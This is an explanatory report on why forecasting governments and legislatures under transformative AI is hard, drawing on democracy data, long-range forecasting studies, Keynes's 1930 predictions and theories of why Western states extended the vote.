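# Why it is hard to forecast governments and other institutions under transformative AI

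## What is being forecast and what makes the question unusual

Forecasting institutions under transformative AI means trying to predict what governments, laws and other lasting social arrangements will look like if AI changes society as much as industrialisation did. It draws on AI forecasting, which mostly concerns what machines will be able to do and by when, and on political science, which mostly explains existing governments. A representative question is whether legislatures elected by all adults will govern most large countries in 2065, and whether those legislatures will hold real power.

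The two halves of that question already seem to have different answers. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, using data from V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts. Of the 92 autocracies, 57 hold multiparty elections for the executive but lack enough freedom of speech and association, or fair enough elections, to qualify as democracies. So 144 of 179 countries and territories, about 80 per cent, hold multiparty elections, while just under half are democracies. The gap is wider among the five most populous countries. The United States, India, Indonesia and Pakistan all hold such elections and China does not, but only the United States counts as a democracy.

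These figures are proxies, because V-Dem classifies regimes by how they choose the executive rather than by what the legislature can do. Twenty-one countries are so close to the dividing line that the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. A forecast for 2065 would be hard even without AI, because the total rose from 36 in 1975 to 95 in 2016 and then fell to 87 for reasons unrelated to AI.

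### Terms

In this report, an institution is a lasting set of rules and roles that organises how people act together, such as an elected legislature, a court system or a tax authority. This is close to ordinary sociological usage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* cites Jonathan Turner's definition as typical, "a complex of positions, roles, norms and values" that organises fairly stable patterns of activity. A parliament can lose all its members at an election and remain the same institution, as long as people keep filling the seats and obeying the laws it passes.

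*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) gave "transformative AI" its usual meaning: AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky wrote it for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that needed a way to identify the most important AI developments. Under his more detailed test, AI would qualify if it could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or if AI-based surveillance or autonomous weapons became the main driver of a transition on that scale.

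Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all non-physical work at least as well as skilled people, though the exact bar varies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) sets it at the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AGI is defined by what a system can do, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effect, so either could arrive without the other. Karnofsky's example is a leap in surveillance, which might transform society even if the systems behind it could do little else. For the question about legislatures, that case may matter more than AI that can do everyone's accounting. Karnofsky's definition also specifies only the size of the change, not whether political institutions change with the economy. If AI transformed an economy as thoroughly as steam transformed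 Britain's, the country's parliament might or might not carry on much as before.

A background condition is a fact about the world that an institution depends on but that people usually leave unstated. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) lists several for the modern state. States have needed their citizens to work in the economy and the administration, pay taxes, and serve in the military. Even routine government relies on most people complying without being forced. Elections are the visible way citizens steer the state, but the paper suggests that the state's need for its citizens may give them more influence than elections do, and that people overlook this because they have never seen a state without that need.

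Whether legislatures depend on these conditions is disputed, but the possibility that they do makes this forecasting problem different from ordinary political prediction. V-Dem's records run from 1789 to 2025, and every state in them needed human workers, soldiers and officials. If AI removes that need, a forecaster has to reason about a kind of state that is not in the data.

### Name, function and successor

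A forecast about an elected legislature might be about whether it survives in name, whether it keeps its function, or what replaces it. People who argue about "the future of democracy" often switch between these questions without noticing.

Survival in name is the easiest to check. An observer in 2065 need only find out whether a body calling itself a parliament still sits and whether all adults may vote for it. Function takes more judgement, because the observer must decide whether the legislature can refuse the executive money, investigate it, and pass laws that officials then follow. Function can weaken quickly while the form holds steady, even without AI. Nord and colleagues find that legislative constraints on the executive in the United States fell by a third in 2025, to their lowest level in over a hundred years, while the electoral parts of the index stayed stable. This finding rests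 on one year of expert ratings, and later data may show a smaller decline.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI could widen such a gap. Elections would continue, and politicians would still hold office and take the formal decisions, but they would turn to AI systems to advise them on what to legislate, to draft the laws, and eventually to tell them what the existing law is. Someone who predicts that parliaments will survive and someone who predicts that they will decline could both have this future in mind.

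The hardest thing to forecast is what would replace a legislature, because no one can list all the possibilities. For example, each adult in 2065 might instruct a personal AI delegate, and the delegates might bargain with one another over laws. Some people who want to strengthen democracy already propose AI delegates. It is hard to say whether this system would be a legislature elected by all adults, an improvement on one, or a replacement for one. A forecaster can estimate the probability that most large countries will have abandoned elected parliaments, even without being able to describe any system those countries might adopt instead.

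### Three kinds of statement about 2065

Claims about the future also differ in how much they commit their authors to. The probabilities below are only illustrations.

- A forecast gives a probability for an outcome: "There is a 60 per cent chance that elected legislatures with real power will govern most large countries in 2065."
- A conditional forecast gives a probability on the assumption that something else happens first: "If AI does most paid work by 2045, that chance is 35 per cent."
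- A scenario describes a possible future without any claim that it is the likely one: "In 2065 parliaments meet and vote as before, on bills that AI systems write and no member can follow."

People in 2065 will be able to compare the forecast with what happened, although a single outcome is weak evidence of whether 60 per cent was the right probability. The conditional forecast lapses if AI has not taken over most paid work by 2045, and nobody can score the scenario.

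*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, recommends conditional questions because an official who knows only that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance. The report compares scenarios to the contingencies of defence planning, where officials prepare for a plausible and serious attack without first agreeing on how probable it is. This is sensible advice for someone who has to prepare, but it does not help someone who wants to know which future to expect.

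### Why machines are easier to forecast than parliaments

Forecasts of AI progress rest on some quantities that have grown steadily for a decade or more. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly trends: a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on AI hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. They warn that each factor is uncertain and that the errors compound, but anyone who disagrees with the forecast can say which factor they think is wrong.

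The next step, from effective compute to abilities, is weaker. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether abilities will grow in proportion to effective compute or far more slowly. They are even less definite about the effects on society. AI might radically change the economy, politics and culture, or it might be a "normal technology" (a phrase they take from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor), with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone and slow enough for societies to adapt. They set aside legal and regulatory constraints.

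There is no similar calculation for parliaments. V-Dem's data series on democracy are longer than any series on computing, but the level of democracy in the average country rose to a peak in 2012 and then fell, and no one can find its level in 2065 by multiplying three growth rates together.

The forecast also has to cover a longer chain of events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects productivity, labour markets or national security. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption. AI may spread faster, because software doesn't require rewiring factories. Most existing methods forecast only when a capability will first exist, and the choice of target matters a great deal. In one survey of AI researchers, the median dates for two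 differently worded milestones were 69 years apart. Even a correct date for when AI begins to reshape the labour market would not settle the question about legislatures, which depends on what voters, ministers, generals and companies then do.

### Why researchers ask now

The question is no longer easy to put off. By late 2026, AI systems had produced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem about quantum computing, written in the proof-checking language Lean. They had also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Genewein and colleagues, who list these results among others, estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under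 a thousand dollars in ten years. Large parts of office work could then become a cheap commodity even if the best systems stopped improving.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give a further reason for urgency. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, while people go on thinking, learning and holding meetings at their usual speed. They give a small, recent example of institutional delay. The US drug regulator's advisers met on the Pfizer–BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency must give 15 days' public notice of these meetings. If institutions adapt that slowly, anyone who wants to prepare them needs some idea beforehand of what they will face.

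*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) reviews upheavals from the invention of writing to the internet and concludes that societies eventually absorbed every one of them through new norms and institutions. This is a fair reply to the view that AI must put an end to government, but it helps much less with the question about 2065. Although states absorbed the Industrial Revolution, the governments of 1900 differed a good deal from those of 1750, above all in who could vote. Societies could likewise absorb AI through new institutions and end up with powerful parliaments, powerless ones or none.

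### A workshop on life after AGI

A one-day workshop held on 14 July 2025 gives a fair picture of how far the work has progressed. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto researcher who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, organised it with colleagues on the subject of "Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria", the stable arrangements that a society with AGI might settle into. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, it brought together researchers and policy experts from universities, industry, government and philanthropy. The topics of the thirteen talks ranged from whether kindness can survive competition to where wealth might accumulate. Two speakers disagreed, partly using formal models, over whether rivalry between states reduces their citizens' welfare. Ten of the thirteen recorded talks last less than ten minutes. The programme lists one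 speaker in political science and one in law.

Duvenaud thought the speakers should have offered more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones, partly because this would have shown outsiders "just how undeveloped thinking in this area is in general". In his write-up, *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, he described the best available plan as "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". He also worried that the meeting would give the false impression that experts had the problem under control. His verdict is not a review of the literature, since he has a known and gloomy position and was judging one event and the people he knows. But it would be odd for an organiser to say this about his own workshop if it were untrue. Later meetings have kept to basic questions. The call for the third, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, planned for May 2026 in Berkeley,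 included the question "what assumptions about civilization will AGI break", which is close to a request for a list of background conditions.

Duvenaud also said, more hopefully, that although the world will change massively, it is "not a total mystery" what the main forces are likely to be. The two remarks are consistent, because a person can be fairly sure that military competition, the sources of tax revenue and the cost of surveillance will all affect what legislatures become, and still have no idea how they will combine.

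Even when the forces are known, the question about 2065 is hard to answer for four separate reasons. Past forecasts provide little evidence of how well anyone can predict institutions that far ahead. Scholars have not settled why modern governments take the form they do. Several background conditions may change together, and nobody knows when or in what order. People will also react to the changes as they happen and to the forecasts themselves.

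## How accurate long-range and social forecasts have been

The best evidence on how well people can forecast politics decades ahead comes from a side project by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist now at the University of Pennsylvania. In the 1980s and 1990s he collected political experts' forecasts, most of which came due within five years. For the side project, in 1988 and 1997, he asked small groups to forecast 25 years ahead, although few people expected anyone to do this well. The last of those forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. None of the questions concerned legislatures, and 25 years is well short of the 39 years from 2026 to 2065, but this seems to be the closest existing test of the question about 2065.

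### Scoring a probability

Tetlock and colleagues mainly use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. A forecast of 90 per cent can earn two scores:

- if the event happens, (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- if it does not happen, (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

A forecaster's record is their average score over many questions. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always answers "50 per cent" gets 0.25 whatever happens.

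When events are rare, a forecaster can get a good (low) score by giving every one of them a probability of zero, because the average score then equals the base rate. If 12 per cent of the countries on a list change, a forecaster who is certain that none will change scores 0.12. A forecaster's score therefore means little until it is compared with the score of a simple rule on the same questions.

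### Bombs and borders

Tetlock asked forecasters which states would have nuclear weapons and where national borders would run, because both change rarely and scholars had already studied their causes. He wanted to give the forecasters a fairer chance than they would have had at naming the American president 25 years ahead. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the probability that each of 21 states, including Pakistan, Iran, Japan and Sweden, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about secessions and border changes. The lists left out highly implausible cases, such as Iceland acquiring nuclear weapons.

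Over 25 years, the answer turned out to be yes for 5 of the 42 nuclear questions and 9 of the 40 border questions, base rates of 12 and 23 per cent. The experts had worked professionally on the topic, and the non-experts were well-educated generalists. The table compares their average Brier scores with those of two simple rules. The base-rate rule had an unfair advantage because it used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known beforehand.

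| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear status** | | | |
| Experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Give every country the base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Predict no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| **Borders and secession** | | | |
| Experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Give every country the base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
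| Predict no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Across all three horizons, the nuclear experts had an average error of 0.034 and the non-experts 0.057. On borders, the experts did very slightly worse than the non-experts (0.097 against 0.092), a difference that could easily be chance. Error also grew about 2.5 times as fast with each extra year on borders as it did on the nuclear topic. Even so, both groups beat both rules at 25 years on both topics, which is more than many people who study forecasting would have predicted.

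The nuclear experts outperformed non-experts by better distinguishing the countries that would build a bomb from those that would not, not simply by giving higher probabilities. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators by Tetlock and colleagues, lists the average 25-year forecasts for each country. Experts gave India, Pakistan and North Korea, which did build bombs, probabilities between 71 and 75 per cent, while non-experts gave them little more than 50. Experts also gave lower probabilities than non-experts to Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, none of which built a bomb. The experts' one conspicuous error was giving Iran a probability of 52 per cent.

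Commentators have offered different explanations for why expertise helps in forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to borders. Poast (2023), in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, points to technical knowledge. A newspaper reader will underestimate how hard a weapon is to build, but can follow a border dispute about as well as a specialist. The political scientist Daniel Treisman proposed that the difference depends on "causal regularity". A nuclear programme has a few requirements, including the technology, the money and a government that thinks the bomb is worth the sanctions. Borders move for reasons that differ between Sudan, Ukraine and Quebec, so a specialist in one knows little about the others. On Treisman's view, expertise helps when a pattern is regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone sees it.

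Forecasting the fate of legislatures seems more like forecasting border changes than the spread of nuclear weapons, because a parliament can lose its power through a coup, an emergency law, a captured court or plain neglect, and no checklist covers every route. However, Treisman's own research found that the effect of economic development on democratisation is easier to predict over long periods than short ones. Part of the question about 2065 may therefore be more predictable than it would seem from looking at parliaments one by one.

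The study is small, as Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge. Four people made all the expert nuclear forecasts in 1988 and eleven made those in 1997, and they were classed as experts by their own description. They spent about a minute on each country. The scale had only eleven points (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on), forecasters were told to round anything closer to zero than to 0.1 down to zero, and 65 per cent of all answers were zero. This rounding has little effect on Brier scores, but it hides the difference between someone who thought a Swedish bomb impossible and someone who gave it a 4 per cent chance. The five nuclear "yes" answers also come from only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea appear in both years. The experts would still have come out ahead if Iran had acquired the bomb, which is the most plausible change to the record.

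### Social scientists in the first year of the pandemic

Social scientists have many theories about why public attitudes change from month to month. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes two tournaments that tested whether those theories help with prediction. In the first, which began in May 2020, 86 teams forecast up to twelve monthly American data series for the following year. In the second, which began that November, 120 teams forecast the next six months. The series covered life satisfaction, positive and negative emotion on social media, support for each main party, political polarisation, and several measures of racial bias and of bias about women's careers. Every team received more than three years of past values.

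The organisers compared the teams' forecasts with those from three methods that need no knowledge of society: the historical average, a straight line through past data, and a random walk, which starts from the latest value and adds random steps of the usual size. In the first tournament, the scientists reliably beat all three on only one of the twelve series, stated bias about women's careers. In the second, they did so on five, all measures of racial or gender bias. For the first tournament, the organisers also asked 802 members of the public to make forecasts from the same data. The scientists were more accurate on four series and no better on the other eight.

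Politics was among the hardest subjects to forecast, even though the party-support figures came from reputable national polls and were some of the best data in the tournament. In the second round, the scientists' error on polarisation was about twice that of the straight-line forecast.

Teams that built their forecasts on past data were more accurate than those that relied only on theory or intuition, and the theory-only forecasts were no better than the public's. Simple statistical models did better than complicated ones. Teams also did better if a member had published on the topic or had entered a forecasting tournament before. A team's confidence in its forecast did not predict its accuracy. Most of these effects were small, and accuracy depended far more on which series was being forecast than on anything about the team.

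Forecasters of institutions under transformative AI can't rely on the method that worked best, extrapolating from past data, because no past data include a state that could do without its people's labour. They have to use theory without data, as the weaker teams did. The Forecasting Collaborative suggests that theory did so poorly partly because social scientists mostly train to explain events after they happen, and partly because they mostly study individuals and small groups, whose behaviour may not add up to the behaviour of a whole society.

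The pandemic, a once-in-a-century health crisis, may have been an unfair test of the social scientists' theories, which were developed in the fairly stable period after the Second World War. Social scientists might do better in a normal year. However, the simple methods were tested in the same crisis, and the organisers had deliberately picked subjects to which theories about disease and isolation were relevant.

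In the first tournament, the teams' forecasts were less accurate for the first six months than for the last six, which suggests that distance in time was not the main problem. Many series jumped when the pandemic struck and then drifted back towards their old levels, so forecasts that stayed close to the old data became more accurate as time passed. When teams forecast the same later months again in the autumn, with half a year of pandemic data, their error fell by about a fifth. Forecasters may also improve quickly once they have seen the first effects of AI on government. But a society that AI has transformed may never drift back, and then forecasts that stay close to the old data will get worse with time.

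### Why old predictions teach so little

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for lessons in the track record of past long-range forecasts for Open Philanthropy and found very few. He notes that most arguments on the subject rely on anecdotes, with believers in long-range forecasting listing predictions that look prescient and skeptics listing failures.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 said that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and it is unclear whether a chess computer counts. A 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to check. But even a precise forecast can be hard to check if nobody collected the right figures. One forecast said that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000, but the sources used to check it had no figures for that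 exact year.

Forecasters also seldom said how confident they were, which makes their accuracy hard to judge. Someone who is right half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50 per cent confidence, but overconfident if they claimed 90. There is usually no simple rule or poll from the time to compare their forecasts with, so nobody can tell whether a correct forecast was hard to make.

The best-known product of professional futurism shows both problems. In *The Year 2000*, published in 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 a panel of eight experts judged about 45 per cent of the list accurate, rating "pervasive business use of computers" highly and human hibernation poorly. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, thinks Kahn and Wiener expected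 90 to 95 per cent of the list to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident, though their wording leaves some doubt. It is hard to judge whether 45 per cent is a poor result, because nobody asked an informed engineer in 1967 which items to expect. If the engineer would have picked out the same 45 items, the book added nothing, but if the engineer would have picked only 20 of them, it did rather well.

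Muehlhauser's remaining reasons concern how people ran these exercises. Most forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, because no one planned to check their forecasts. Hardly any study could show which methods affected accuracy. And the questions were often so unlike those forecasters face today that it is hard to know which lessons still apply.

These faults are at least as bad in predictions about government as in predictions about technology. It is easy to check whether a satellite broadcasts to homes, but anyone judging the prediction "democracy will be hollowed out by 2065" would first have to decide whether to check that a parliament still exists or that it still does its job.

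### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, made a forecast about both the economy and daily life that is precise enough to check. Writing during a slump, when many people thought progress was over, he predicted that the standard of living in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years. He thought that people, with their material needs nearly met, would share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, and would do even that mainly to stay content.

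Keynes's growth forecast has held up well. His range implies growth of 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. Crafts (2022), in *The 15‐Hour Week*, puts British output per person in 2011 at 5.15 times its 1931 level, so Britain had reached the range almost twenty years early, despite growing more slowly than most rich countries. Keynes made his forecast "assuming no important wars and no important increase in population", and growth reached the scale he predicted even though that condition failed within a decade.

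Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour week, or 780 hours a year, was far out. British men worked about 2,500 hours a year in 1931 and 1,840 in 2011. That is a fall of just over a quarter, but his forecast required a fall of more than two thirds. There is also little sign that the decline has sped up. OECD figures in JILPT's *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), a table from a Japanese labour research institute, show that the average British worker, men and women together, worked 1,526 hours in 2000 and 1,541 in 2016.

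Crafts partly defends Keynes's prediction. A 20-year-old man could expect less than five years of retirement in 1931 and more than sixteen in 2011. Over a whole lifetime, men's time outside paid work rose by 58 per cent, slightly more than the 53 per cent that Crafts thinks a lifetime version of Keynes's prediction would have implied. Keynes made no such prediction, so Crafts had to guess what he would have assumed about pensions and life expectancy. Even on this generous reading, Keynes did not foresee where the free time would go. Much of it went into retirement, and some went into housework because husbands did more at home as their wives took jobs. The share of married women in Britain who were employed rose from 10 per cent in 1931 to 49 per cent in 1971.

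Keynes correctly predicted how much richer people would become, but he was wrong about what they would do with the money. The surprises came largely from social arrangements such as retirement and the division of work within marriage. Ninety years later, economists still disagree about why he was wrong. Some say new products created new wants, or that people spend to keep up with their neighbours. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* blames the well-off for taking most of the gains in productivity since the 1980s. Crafts adds that people who expect a long retirement have to work more beforehand to pay for it. Anyone who now predicts that AI will make people several times richer, and then deduces how they will work or vote, is making the same kind of inference as Keynes without an agreed explanation of why his failed.

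Keynes also predicted that people would come to see the love of money as a "somewhat disgusting morbidity", and that societies would drop customs they kept only because those customs helped capital grow. These predictions are the closest the essay comes to forecasting institutions, but nobody can score them. A single essay cannot settle much anyway, because the conclusion depends on which example is chosen. As Poast notes, people still admire Keynes for a different work, *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* (1919), which warned of the dangers the Treaty of Versailles was creating.

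### What carries over to AI

Tetlock's results cover 25 fairly quiet years. He asked about borders only in 1997, after the revolutions of 1989, which surprised most observers, and the break-up of the Soviet Union. Forecasts about transformative AI will cover a much more turbulent period, so the measured scores probably overstate how accurate those forecasts will be.

The people Tetlock and colleagues call radical sceptics go further, arguing that small accidents can change the course of history and that no one can tell beforehand which ones will matter or whether events will return to their old course. On this view, a success such as the nuclear forecasts is mostly luck, helped by someone "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Taleb and co-authors similarly object to using "sports-like tournaments" to judge the risk of extreme events. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) reply in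 *False Dichotomy Alert* that the research never set out to do that. Their answer is reasonable, but transformative AI is an extreme event by definition, so it leaves forecasters of transformative AI without help.

The 1997 group also gave probabilities for nuclear war. The nuclear experts put the chance of a war within ten years at 5 per cent on average, and the others put it at 13 per cent. There was no war, so the experts scored better. Had one broken out in that period, the experts' average error score over the 10-year and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, against 0.73 for everyone else, where higher is worse. Whoever gives an event the lower probability scores worse if it happens, so a good record in quiet times cannot identify the people to trust about an upheaval. Tetlock and colleagues suggest using the logarithmic score for catastrophes instead, because it penalizes forecasters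 far more heavily for treating an event as nearly impossible when it then occurs.

Moderate optimists, whom Tetlock and colleagues call meliorists, give more weight to what the forecasters achieved under bad conditions. Even for border changes 25 years ahead, if one place changed and another did not, there was about a three-in-four chance that forecasters had given the first a higher probability. People might do better with more time, better training and a finer scale. The optimists argue that ignoring this record entirely would require certainty that a break in history had made the past useless as a guide. Tetlock and colleagues also project their curves beyond 25 years. On those projections, nuclear experts would still beat a coin toss a century ahead, while border forecasts would become no better than one just after 50 years. A forecast made now for 2065 would fall within that limit.

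The coin toss, which scores 0.25, is easy to beat, however. Always forecasting "no change" scored 0.23 on borders. The projection also assumes that the rate of change will stay the same. Suppose a forecaster knows that about 23 per cent of such questions have ended in change, and answers "23 per cent" every time. At the old rate, this scores about 0.17, as in the table. If AI raised the rate to 50 per cent, the same answers would score 0.32, worse than a coin toss.

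The sceptics therefore have the better case about probabilities, because nobody knows what the new rate would be, but the optimists have a fair case that forecasters could still rank countries by risk. The nuclear experts owed most of their lead to telling likely cases from unlikely ones, and someone could keep that skill even while badly misjudging how many cases there will be. A forecaster might greatly underestimate the danger to legislatures in general and still be right about which ones are most at risk. That would hold only as long as the factors that made legislatures safe or vulnerable in the past still had the same effect. If rich countries keep strong parliaments partly because their governments need skilled taxpayers, AI could remove that need and make those parliaments less secure.

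Newer forecasts, including those of current expert panels on AI, may eventually settle some of this, but the long-range ones cannot be checked for decades. Many of the most useful forecasts will never be scored. Poast gives the example of John Mearsheimer, a scholar of international relations who predicted in 1990 that Europe would return to large-scale war, on the assumption that NATO would dissolve. NATO expanded instead. Poast considers the forecast "actually quite accurate" once one takes the condition into account, but that is too generous, because the condition was never met and so the forecast was never tested. Many conditional forecasts about AI and government will go untested for the same reason.

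## Rival explanations of modern government and what each predicts about AI

Historians know fairly well when Western countries let most adults vote, but social scientists still disagree about why. The disagreement hardly affects a forecast for the next election, but it matters if one of the possible causes is about to disappear. Suppose that in 2065 AI does nearly all paid work, its owners pay nearly all the tax and machines do most of the fighting, so states no longer need most citizens' labour, taxes or military service. Whether elections with universal suffrage would survive depends on whether that need had sustained them.

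*The Future and Its Friends*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, claims that every institution rests on "almost wholly unstated" assumptions about what is hard and what is easy, and that technology determines which is which. Even if that is right, a forecaster still needs to know which assumptions elections rest on. Five well-known explanations of modern government differ on this, so they lead to different forecasts from the same starting point.

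### Bargaining over taxes and soldiers

The historical sociologist Charles Tilly traced modern states back to war. European rulers needed money and men to fight their neighbours. They could take both by force, but people hid their income, deserted or rebelled, so bargaining was often easier. Rulers gave the people who paid and fought some say in how the state was run. As armies and tax rolls grew to include most of the population, more people had something to bargain with. The political scientist Margaret Levi added that no state has the means to force everyone to pay, so it relies on most people paying more or less willingly.

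Kulveit and colleagues base much of their political argument on Tilly and Levi. States had reason to pay for schools because they needed educated workers, and to extend political rights because they needed motivated soldiers. If AI removes those needs, states lose both reasons. A government funded by taxes from AI companies loses little by neglecting its citizens' skills or opinions, and it can roll back their liberties with less harm to itself.

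On this view, elections will continue but matter less and less. Sharing out the profits from AI would not restore voters' influence, and Kulveit and colleagues think it could make voters' position worse. The state now depends on taxpayers for its money, but people who lived on state payments would depend on the state, and would have to trust it to keep paying just as it stopped needing them.

*Position* (2026) uses the same reasoning to argue for taxing AI use. It compares a state living on AI revenue to a rentier state, one that lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. It urges governments to pass a "token tax", a tax on the small units of text that language models process, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. But a token tax would itself make the state live on AI revenue. It might pay for welfare, but it would not restore citizens' bargaining power. The paper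 also claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Their governments have spent a good deal of oil money on citizens while giving them little say in how they are governed. That is closer to what the bargaining explanation predicts, because that explanation is about people's influence rather than their comfort.

Strictly, the explanation predicts that legislatures will listen to whoever pays, which may not make them weak. If a dozen AI companies supplied most of a state's revenue, they might want a strong parliament that answered to them, as landowners did when few other people could vote. Tilly's account also concerns how people gained rights, and they may not lose those rights when rulers no longer need their citizens, because voters who already have a parliament can use it to defend themselves.

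### The threat of revolt

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that rich rulers let poor people vote, despite the risk that poor voters would tax the rich, because the rulers feared revolution and the vote was the only promise poor people would believe.

In their model, a rich elite rules a poor majority. The poor are able to revolt only in some years, perhaps during a slump or after a lost war. When they threaten to, the elite can offer them either money or the vote. It would rather offer money, because it can stop paying once the danger has passed. The poor know this, so they may not accept.

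Some invented numbers show how this works. Say that average income is 30, that the poor are 80 per cent of the population and earn 10 each, and that people will stop producing for the market if the tax rate goes above 30 per cent. A poor person's yearly income is then:

- 10 if the elite rules and pays nothing
- 16 if everyone pays 30 per cent and the state shares the money out equally
- 13 after a revolution that destroys 65 per cent of the country's wealth and divides the rest among the poor

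The vote is worth 16 a year, because a poor majority would set the highest workable tax every year. The elite's promise is worth less, because the elite will pay only when it is afraid. If people value next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's, and *q* is the chance of a threat in any given year, the promise is worth the equivalent of

16 − 0.9 × (1 − *q*) × 6

a year, where 6 is the payment that a poor person loses in a quiet year. If a threat arises in one year out of five, the promise is worth 11.7. Revolution is worth 13, so the poor will revolt unless they get the vote. If a threat arises in three years out of five, the promise is worth 13.8 and money is enough to keep the peace. The two options are equal when *q* is about 44 per cent.

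Elites therefore extend the vote when the threat of revolution is rare and make welfare payments when it is frequent. Acemoglu and Robinson use this odd result to explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe in the late nineteenth century, got Bismarck's welfare programme, while Britain and France, with weaker labour movements, extended voting rights. They also quote Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's 1832 reform, who opposed universal suffrage and told Parliament that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The next reform, in 1867, came a year after riots in Hyde Park and raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million.

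AI could weaken or strengthen the threat of revolution. Machines that police and fight would make a revolution destroy more wealth. If it destroyed 75 per cent of the country's wealth instead of 65, each poor person would be left with 9.4, less than the 10 they already have. The poor would never revolt, and the elite would concede nothing. But AI might also take poor people's jobs. If their income fell from 10 to 4 while the average stayed at 30, they would gain by revolting even if it left them with only 9.4, and the elite would have to make concessions again. The forecast depends on which effect is larger.

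The 2000 model leaves out repression. In *Democratization or Repression?*, Acemoglu and Robinson add it and argue that small concessions can look like weakness and lead to bigger demands, so an elite may have to choose between cracking down and granting full democracy. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human soldiers and police can refuse orders or let a government fall. A machine army under firm control would remove that risk, which is one reason AI could make a crackdown more attractive.

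The 2000 model gives no forecast for countries where people can already vote, because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take the vote back. They acknowledge that coups happen, but argue that excluding people becomes difficult once they have formed parties. This is reasonable for the period they study. In 2065, however, the machines that made revolt hopeless might also make it easy to take the vote away. The explanation would then predict that elections last in established democracies only as long as abolishing them is not worth the effort, and that few other countries adopt them.

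The threat of revolt also explains only part of universal suffrage. The suffragettes bombed railway stations but never threatened a revolution, and Acemoglu and Robinson accept that British women won the vote mostly because attitudes towards women changed. The theory also assumes that poor voters will redistribute as much as they can, but Acemoglu, Robinson and colleagues later found that democracy does not uniformly reduce inequality.

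### The narrow corridor

In a 2019 book, Acemoglu and Robinson extended the argument from the vote to liberty in general. They argue that people are free only where the state and society are about equally strong. They call a state too weak to keep order or protect rights an "absent Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. A state that is too strong becomes a "despotic Leviathan" and suppresses its people. Free countries stay in the "narrow corridor" between the two, where the state and society keep competing for power and neither wins.

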